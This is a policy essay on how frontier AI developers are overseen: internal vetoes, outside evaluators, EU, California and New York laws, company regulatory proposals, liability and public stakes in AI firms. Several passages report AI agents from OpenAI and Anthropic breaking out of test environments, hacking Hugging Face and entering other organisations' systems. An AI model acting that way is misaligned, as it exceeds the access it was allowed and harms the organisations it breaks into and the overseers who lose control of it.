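Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to answer three questions in public: who inside the company can block a decision and who is accountable for approving it; who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. A company that has never tested this power should say so. The questions are good, though three of the four co-authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions and so have an interest in the remedy.

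OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed training, but managers seem to have made these decisions and could have decided otherwise. The one clear case of a board using its strongest power against a chief executive is the dismissal of Altman, which lasted five days. It is also unclear how much effect a worried employee's objection has. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record each objection before the decision, along with the name of whoever overrode it, and protect the person who raised it.

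No evaluator outside a leading AI company has the power to stop a training run or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose creating that power by contract. An outside supervisor could block three kinds of action: starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

Meta has already accepted something similar on a smaller scale. Its Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts, and Meta complies. The board now picks its own new members, although Meta is still its only funder. One of its founding members wrote the Just Security article and recommends the same approach for AI. But restoring a deleted video costs Meta almost nothing, while halting a frontier model could cost billions of dollars, so Meta's compliance is weak evidence that an AI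 company would obey an order to halt a model.

Whether checks can keep pace with development may be the hardest question to answer. OpenAI needed about two months, from May to July 2026, to understand the suspicious traffic from its AI agents, even though its engineers could look at anything. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They also want companies to set rules in advance about which checks must be complete before the next step.

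A company could publish those numbers now without anyone's permission. Accepting an outsider's veto is much harder, because a company that did so alone would risk falling behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the veto take effect only once a set number of companies have signed. They concede that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, since a company could withdraw or move the work abroad if stopping would waste years of work. They expect lasting oversight to need a statute.

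## Laws and outside inspection

A company can withdraw from a contract or rewrite its own promises, but it can't opt out of a law without leaving the market the law covers. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws aimed at frontier AI. Under a US executive order, the federal government asks companies for early access to models, but they can refuse. Of these four measures, only the EU law lets officials stop a release, and they had not used that power by early December 2026.

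### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every company that offers one in the EU must keep technical records, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duties are heavier for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must look for and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, which may be long before release.

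These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the Commission's powers increase in steps. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the models, can demand documents. If the documents aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the company to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also offer commitments during talks with the office, which the Commission can make legally binding.

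The office sent its first formal requests in August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of the most advanced models for information about security, outside testing and how they monitor use. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries. In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

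The first serious case concerns break-ins in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

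The Commission may lose this case, because the Act exempts research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Act doesn't apply during a test but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This argument is weak, because a company doesn't put a model on the market by losing control of it. Bloomberg's sources suggested another theory, that the incidents show the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. That theory would be stronger if the models involved, or earlier versions of them, were already on sale in Europe, because the duty to assess their risks would already have begun. If the companies win, the Act won't cover the stage at which these accidents happened.

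### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal deployment. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

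SB 53 follows the idea of "trust but verify", as Ziosi explains in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Companies know the technology best, so they design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, while officials check it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, objects that the verification is missing. It argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the attorney general would have to rely on press reports, tips from employees and his own suspicions.

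The Hugging Face hack exposed a different weakness in SB 53, which counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. The state said that the hack did not meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his tougher 2024 bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

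California sued OpenAI anyway. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August, served a subpoena in September and filed the suit on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's ban on unfair business practices by using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI has called the hack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls. No penalty under SB 53, the state's law for AI companies, had been reported by early December, so California's general business law has so far been more useful against an AI company than SB 53.

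New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed had maximum fines ten times as high and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

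### The federal order of 2 June

Under President Trump's order, a company whose model passes the National Security Agency's classified threshold for hacking skill can give the government and selected partners up to 30 days' access before release. The reviews began in August. The order sets no penalty for declining, but the Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June gave companies a reason to take part.

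The review gives defenders a head start, but nobody decides afterward whether the model is safe enough to sell. Because the tests are secret, hackers can't learn what the agency is looking for, and companies can't train a model to score just under the threshold. But outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible, or whether officials apply it equally to companies the president likes and dislikes.

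The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, does most other federal testing. It tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' consent, but the EU's AI Office can demand access.

### OpenAI's plan: a test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) asks Congress to make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI would examine a model before its public release and recommend safeguards, but could not block the release. The company would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also pay for a yearly audit, and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check how companies use models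 internally and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Once this system existed, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

OpenAI argues that elected governments should set the rules and that one national standard gives companies certainty. The plan would also benefit OpenAI, which would keep the final say over its own releases and avoid some state regulation.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviews the plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, and asks what it would take to make the plan work. Her main worry is that companies could face a period with no working rules, because Congress can override state laws in a day but the tests, definitions and assessors meant to replace them may take years to develop. She also expects lawsuits over which state laws cover "the same" risks. In Bonta's case, for example,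 a court would have to decide whether a nuisance claim over a hack is frontier safety regulation or ordinary business law.

The deadline rule is the weakest part of the plan because it lets a release go ahead automatically if CAISI doesn't finish testing in time. OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September 2026. If CAISI could test only one model a month, two of those could have gone out untested, and the rule would constrain companies least when they were releasing models fastest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

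The plan also had a gap that became obvious within weeks. Companies would have to report incidents involving "deployed models", a rule that might not have covered the Hugging Face hack because it happened during testing. OpenAI seems to have learned from this, and in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or under evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

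### Proposals that would let the government say no

Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic published its own. Khan describes it as a testing system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. An airliner needs the FAA's approval before it can carry passengers, and the agency can ground it later if a fault appears. Part of the attraction for Anthropic is that a binding rule would also hold back its rivals, whereas delaying its own model voluntarily would not.

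Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic objected. The objection was consistent with Anthropic's plan, because the company had asked for a government veto based on test results and these restrictions were not based on any.

Licensing goes further, because a company may not act until an agency gives permission. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. They wanted officials to examine a developer before it could do harm. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind and told senators that requiring government approval for releases would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. If the agency is overloaded, licensing holds the model back until the agency has time, whereas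 OpenAI's 2026 plan lets the company release it.

### Licensed private assessors

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments license private regulators. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum level of risk, and all AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator to show that they met it. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking, and could pay higher salaries than a ministry can.

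Private assessors might also compete by being lenient, since the company they assess chooses and pays them. Licensing assessors helps only if the government checks their work and removes bad ones, which requires some of the expertise it was relying on them to provide. Khan adds that private assessment suits industries with too many firms for officials to inspect, which is why the US government uses it to check the security of cloud services. Since there are roughly five frontier developers, she thinks government inspectors could be faster to set up and more independent.

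### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. This gives the company, which knows most about the risk, a reason to reduce it, without officials having to understand the technology in advance. Most American victims have to show that the company was careless or its product defective. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat software, including AI, as a product, so that people injured by a defect don't have to prove carelessness.

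Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would go further for the most dangerous AI and make companies pay for harm whether or not they were careless. He would also let courts award extra damages after an incident that could easily have been much worse. The Hugging Face hack might qualify, since the actual losses are probably a poor measure of what such an agent could do to a hospital.

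OpenAI's plan opposes a blanket exemption from liability for severe harm, but it doesn't say how careful a company must be or who may sue. Khan thinks the other duties would have little force until someone settles both questions. Even a perfect liability law would not fully deter the worst outcomes, because a company would go bankrupt long before it paid for the damage. Anthropic, for example, has roughly $226 billion available, while a severe pandemic can cost trillions. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

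### The rules compared

The first four rows are existing rules and the others are proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Who must report | Who inspects | Who can stop a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the most advanced | The AI Office and its appointed experts | The Commission, within the EU | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
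| SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Nobody routinely | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | A state office, mainly through companies' filings | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody; companies may volunteer | Federal agencies | Nobody | None |
| OpenAI's plan | Large frontier developers | CAISI, auditors and certified assessors | Nobody | Left to Congress |
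| Anthropic's plan | Frontier developers | Testers in an FAA-style system | The federal government | A blocked or reversed release |
| Licensing | Anyone who wants a licence | The licensing agency | The agency | Loss of the licence |
| Licensed private assessors | Companies, to their assessor | The assessor, under government supervision | Depends on the law | Loss of the assessor's approval |
| Liability | Nobody in advance | Courts, after harm | A court, in rare cases | Damages, usually without a fixed limit |

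Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, so the largest EU fine would be $1.05 billion, or eleven days' revenue. The largest SB 53 fine for one violation would be 0.003 per cent of annual revenue, or 15 minutes' revenue. A company could be liable for several violations, and bad publicity may hurt more than the fine, but a fine this small can't by itself deter a company.

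Even the EU fine is only about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. A company might accept the fine to release a model before its rivals. Losing access to the whole EU market would be much harder to accept, so the EU's power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent.

### Can inspectors keep up?

Regulators need capable staff to use their legal powers. When enforcement began, the EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor companies, according to the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising AI models by 2030. In the United States, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, by Khan's estimate, while Anthropic spends about that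 much on computing and infrastructure every day.

The FAA's handling of Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a regulator can fail even when it has all the legal power it needs. The agency left much of the aircraft's safety approval to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, it grounded the aircraft in March 2019, later than regulators in China and Europe did.

An inspector doesn't need as large a budget as an AI company, because the main costs of testing, according to Khan, are skilled staff and secure computers. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack, such as classified information about biological weapons and foreign hackers. The EU can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. More money would solve much of the staffing problem.

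Independence is harder to secure because the people who understand frontier models keep moving between companies, government and research groups. For example, by the time the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had gone to the California office that receives companies' reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

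Time may be the main limit on inspectors, since the federal review lasts at most 30 days and METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks. Inspectors who followed a model throughout its training could start work earlier, but the federal review doesn't provide for that.

### Rules that go out of date

SB 53 was eight months old when California had to explain why the law didn't cover the Hugging Face hack. Thresholds based on training compute also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may soon have the abilities that worried legislators in models above that threshold.

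The usual way to keep AI rules current is to put the aims in the law and let an agency update the details. The European Commission, for example, can change the AI Act's training threshold without a new law. California's legislature decided against this approach in SB 53. Early drafts let the attorney general revise key definitions, but the final version only has a state department recommend changes to legislators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

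Agencies can be slow too. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and Khan notes that four years later officials still hadn't settled on a definition of a reportable incident. She also warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the companies that know most. Public consultation would reduce that influence but slow the revisions. A broad definition of a reportable incident would lead to some unnecessary reports, but it would probably do less harm than another narrow definition that doesn't cover the next hack.

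### The cost to small companies

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use a $500 million revenue threshold to spare start-ups most of the cost of compliance. Very few start-ups have revenue close to that amount, and those that do can afford an auditor.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Such a company could train a frontier model and still escape most of SB 53's duties. A threshold based on training costs would cover it.

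The EU's maximum fine, by contrast, is proportionally larger for small companies. It is never less than €15 million, which is 15 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of €100 million a year, compared with 3 per cent for a giant. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to go that high, but the risk may still worry a small company's investors. Khan raises a related problem with OpenAI's plan, under which a start-up would pay the full cost of tests and audits as soon as it reached the frontier. Governments could avoid this by basing fees on revenue.

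### The risk of political misuse

A government that can stop a dangerous model can also stop one whose answers it dislikes, as China's can, or one whose developer has annoyed it, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Khan accepts that OpenAI's plan has a legitimate aim, which is to prevent a single official from blocking what a company offers the public, but the plan does this by giving up the only firm way to stop a disaster.

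However, the government can block models even if a testing agency lacks that power. The Commerce Department used export law to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A statute could be safer for companies than export law if it listed the dangers that justify a block, required officials to publish the evidence as far as security allowed, and left out political content.

Political pressure can also stop officials from acting. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with Washington. The Commission might hesitate to withdraw an American model for fear of tariffs, whatever its experts found.

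Independent agencies are the traditional protection against both kinds of pressure, but they are weaker in the United States than they used to be because Trump has dismissed members of commissions that Congress meant to protect from the president. Courts offer more protection if they can act quickly. A law could make any block expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Officials could still respond to an emergency, but they would have to defend their evidence in court to keep the block in place.

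## Public ownership: stakes, wealth funds and nationalisation

A government that owns shares in an AI company is entitled to part of its profits. If those shares carry enough votes, it can also overrule the managers without passing a rule or going to court. In 2026 Sam Altman, Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all favoured some public ownership of AI companies. Sanders wanted that ownership to bring control, while Altman and Trump talked mostly about money.

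The table orders the options by how much control the US government would gain over an existing company. A new public developer comes last because it would leave the existing companies alone.

| Option | What the government gets | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stake without votes | A share of profits and of any rise in value | The company's agreement; for a permanent public fund, an act of Congress |
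| Stake with votes and board seats | A say in who runs the company | The company's agreement, or an act of Congress that compels it |
| Special share | A veto over listed decisions | The company's agreement, usually in return for an approval |
| Soft nationalisation | Growing control through contracts, vetoes, stakes and security rules | Mostly powers that officials already have |
| Full takeover | Everything the company owns | An act of Congress and compensation for shareholders |
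| New public developer | Complete control of one developer | Money from Congress |

### Intel, MP Materials and U.S. Steel

The Trump administration has already used some of these options outside AI software. In August 2025 it took nearly 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel by converting $11.1 billion of grants into shares (Thubron 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). The government got no board seats. It may buy another 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority control of its factories, according to the news site SAN. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly told Intel's chief executive to resign, so the government had more influence over the company than a passive stake would suggest.

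A month earlier the Pentagon had put $400 million into MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and become its largest shareholder, with about 15 per cent. The Pentagon also guaranteed the company a minimum price for its output and promised to buy magnets from a new factory for ten years, which makes it the company's most important customer as well.

The US government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel has no financial value but lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions. The government had the leverage to get it because the company's Japanese buyer, Nippon Steel, needed the president's permission for the purchase. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop work at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened to use the veto.

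A special share in an AI company could give officials a veto over model releases, a power the federal review lacks. An American AI company has less reason to agree to one than Nippon Steel had, since it isn't asking permission for a takeover. But foreign investment could give officials a chance to seek a special share, because they can review some minority investments on security grounds. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest funding round, and the Saudi company Humain became a significant shareholder in xAI, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

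### OpenAI's offer of 5 per cent

According to Thubron, Altman first suggested a public stake to Trump in 2025. On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Four weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5 per cent stake. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that OpenAI's executives wanted other leading American AI companies to give the same share. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and helps pay residents a yearly dividend.

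OpenAI was then worth $852 billion, so its 5 per cent would have come to $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each US resident. By November investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion. The table shows what a fund could pay if it distributed 4 per cent of its value a year. The last two rows use Sanders's estimate that a 50 per cent stake in the largest AI companies, including some that supply computing, is worth $7 trillion.

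| Public stake | Value | Per resident | Yearly payout per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, July price | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI, November price | $62.5 billion | $183 | $7 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,050 | $82 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |

A public stake in OpenAI alone would pay each American about the price of a sandwich a year. Stakes across the industry would pay $82, which is worth having but would not replace anyone's wages. The government already has a larger claim on these companies through the corporate tax, which takes 21 per cent of profits, but a stake can gain value before a company makes any taxable profit.

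The offer would give the government almost no control. Only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the company's directors, so even a 5 per cent stake with ordinary votes couldn't put anyone on the board. The stake could let the government sue the directors for neglecting OpenAI's mission, because shareholders need only 2 per cent to do so. A government that wanted influence over safety might find this right more useful than the dividend, unless OpenAI required it to waive the right.

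Observers can only guess at OpenAI's motives. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* suggests that close ties to the government would protect the company from regulation. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, adds that a government stake could be insurance against Chinese competition and a failure to become profitable. OpenAI would also not be at a disadvantage to its rivals if they all gave up 5 per cent too.

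### Sanders's bill for half

Senator Bernie Sanders published his bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. The shares would go to a fund run by seven commissioners. The president would nominate them from a list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, says the commissioners would use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. In an earlier article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also promised the government equal representation on each company's board.

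Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 for the public to own half. If the tax is instead half of the existing shares, the company would issue only 50 and the public would own a third.

With half the votes, the fund could block decisions but not force them through. Its stake would still end founder control because, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, it would receive shares in exact proportion to those already issued. If Meta's AI business kept Meta's share structure, the fund would get half of each class of shares, including those with ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg's share of the vote would fall from about 60 per cent to about 30.

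The payments promised in the bill would weaken the public control it also promises. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, or a little over $1,000 per person at the start. Most of these companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise much of the money. If it raised all the money by selling shares, its 50 per cent stake in the companies would shrink to about 30 per cent after ten years.

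Companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other operations. AT&T took about two years to break up in the 1980s, and Google uses AI in nearly all its products. The courts would probably have to rule on the tax. Sanders calls it an excise, which Congress can levy without dividing the bill among the states by population. The Constitution requires that division for a direct tax on property. Shareholders would surely argue that taking half a company is a direct tax on property, or a seizure without compensation.

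Sanders had no official cosponsors when he released the text, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could still veto a new version.

### Since July

OpenAI and the government had announced no deal by early December. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the AI companies but said he "might" take stakes in them. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Trump pointed to Intel, where he said the government had made about $60 billion. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company.

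Trump's officials disagreed about what to do with any shares. Fortune relays a report that Lutnick supported a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the money into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children. Bessent's idea has progressed faster, perhaps because it can use gifts. In September the Treasury allowed the accounts to hold donated shares, and Elon Musk says he plans to give every American child a share of SpaceX in 2027, according to Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions*. Such gifts spread the wealth but don't give the public any collective say in what the companies do.

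In October Anthropic promised 5 per cent of its shares to a fund of its own, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. That would be about $100 billion at the company's value after its first day of trading, more than twice what OpenAI's July offer was worth. But the fund is part of Anthropic, which will decide who benefits. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* explains that Anthropic chose a legal form that has to disclose less than a charitable foundation and, unlike one, does not have to spend a minimum amount each year. The public could receive a lot of money this way, but could not vote out the people in charge if they spent it badly.

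### Control without shares

In November Trump helped to decide who runs Nvidia, although the government owned none of the company. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive over alleged misconduct, and the board at first refused to take him back. It reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government". Trump told CNBC that he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers*. Some employees and well-known Silicon Valley figures also wanted Huang back, so Trump may not have been decisive. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that the next day Trump said he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia too. An expert quoted in Osmonbekov's *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (2026) calls this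 way of dealing with business "chaotic state capitalism".

Soft nationalisation means growing state control without a takeover, through such pressure and through contracts, vetoes, stakes and security rules. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks it has already begun. His definition includes subsidies and export controls, so it would also count US aircraft makers as softly nationalised decades ago. A more important test is whether officials can get a company to do what it would otherwise refuse. In 2026 they could delay a release and switch off two models, but the Pentagon's pressure as a customer didn't get Anthropic to drop its two restrictions.

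Soft nationalisation needs no new law, so it is the most likely form of state control. It is also the hardest to hold to account, because Congress never votes on it and a phone call to a company's board leaves little for a court to review.

### A full takeover

A president can't seize a company without authority from Congress. When Harry Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no such authority. Congress can authorise a takeover, as it had before Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in 1917, but the Constitution requires fair compensation. At recent prices, OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $3.25 trillion together, roughly three-fifths of what the federal government collects in a year.

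That money would buy the government the models and the cash, but not most of the chips, which belong to cloud providers. Many of the engineers might leave if the Pentagon became their employer, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when the board dismissed Altman.

In the best-known forecast of a takeover, *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running a project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture with the companies, rather than an outright seizure. He argued that start-ups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, that decisions about such a powerful technology belong in a chain of command, and that a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety instead of racing American rivals. Charles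 Jennings, a former AI executive, had called for nationalisation in 2023, comparing AI to atomic energy. Sanders bases his case on democracy and would take only half of each company.

Each of these arguments has a serious weakness. The Manhattan Project had military security, yet Soviet spies inside it passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. A single project would end the race between American companies but not the race with China, and the president who would control it has rejected calls to slow down. Democratic control would depend on how much Congress and the courts could learn about a secret project.

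Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, argued in 2024 that a single Western project would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. After a merger, no rival could help outsiders detect abuse, and the president could replace the remaining developer's managers if they refused an order. Trump has already shown an interest in what models say, ordering federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only models that met his administration's standard of political neutrality.

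Adam Thierer objects to public ownership on economic grounds. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he argues that officials would replace competition with political choices about which companies and technical approaches to support, and that progress would slow. He rejects small stakes for the same reason as a takeover, and prefers broad taxes and general rules. His argument is persuasive against a takeover, although the Manhattan Project shows that a government can work fast when it has one clear goal. It is much weaker against a non-voting 5 per cent stake, which would leave technical choices with the company.

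A takeover might also alarm other countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that China would respond to an American Manhattan Project for AI, possibly with sabotage. China may react the same way to a private company close to superhuman AI, but officials in Beijing would find an openly military project harder to ignore.

### A public developer

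Instead of taking over a company, the government could set up its own AI developer. It would need money from Congress, but it wouldn't have to take anyone's property or get a company's consent. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal made the security case for public AI in 2024, arguing that the government shouldn't depend on a few contractors for something so important. The Pentagon's months of trouble replacing Claude support their argument. A public developer would also train people who could later inspect the companies.

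For a public AI developer, pay is a smaller obstacle than computing power. A public corporation needn't follow the federal pay scale. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company that the US government owns, has paid its chief executive about $10 million a year. But even the Energy Department's planned Solstice machine would have far less computing power than Anthropic already uses, and a public developer would have to compete with AI companies for more chips.

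In 2025 two Swiss public universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose weights, training data and methods are all open. It was trained with less computing power than the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Apertus is useful for research and for public services that need to know how a model works, but it is far from the frontier and couldn't have replaced Claude in the Pentagon. A public developer that reached the frontier would give the government its own supplier, but it would also add a competitor to the race and leave the private models as they were.

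### Owner, customer and regulator

Any government stake in an AI company creates a conflict of interest, because the government gains as an owner when the company grows but sometimes has to stop it as a regulator. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a small stake would give the government a financial reason to help the company. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, notes that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them.

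Suppose officials blocked a dangerous model and OpenAI lost a tenth of its value. A 5 per cent stake would lose about $6 billion, which is little to the federal government. If the same fall hit every company in Sanders's fund, the fund would lose $700 billion and each American's yearly payment would drop by about $100, which voters would notice. Alaska's governor roughly halved the state's dividend in 2016 to help close a budget gap, and the resulting anger probably helped end his time in office.

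A similar arrangement already exists in the chip trade. Since January 2026 the Treasury has been entitled to a share of the proceeds when companies sell certain AI chips to China. The government therefore earns more when it approves more of the sales that its export controls are meant to limit.

A stake could also lead the government to rescue a failing AI company. The Decoder compares this to 2008, when governments bailed out banks they considered too big to fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could pay for one with other money.

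As safeguards, Kalash proposes that a separate public fund hold the shares, instead of a ministry that regulates AI companies or buys from them. The fund would have limited voting rights or none, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a purely financial task. The companies would get no protection from competition law or liability, no preference in government contracts and no promise of a bailout. Norway's oil fund goes further by investing only abroad, so it doesn't own the companies that the Norwegian government regulates. An American AI fund couldn't copy that, since the companies it would want to own are nearly all American.

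These safeguards would suit OpenAI's offer, which is about income, but not Sanders's bill, because a fund without votes can't block anything. Sanders instead proposes giving the votes to commissioners from both parties, with strict rules on conflicts of interest. But the president would nominate them. If the courts also let him dismiss them, as Trump has dismissed members of other commissions, he could gain control of half the votes in every large American AI company.

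## What other countries can do, alone and together

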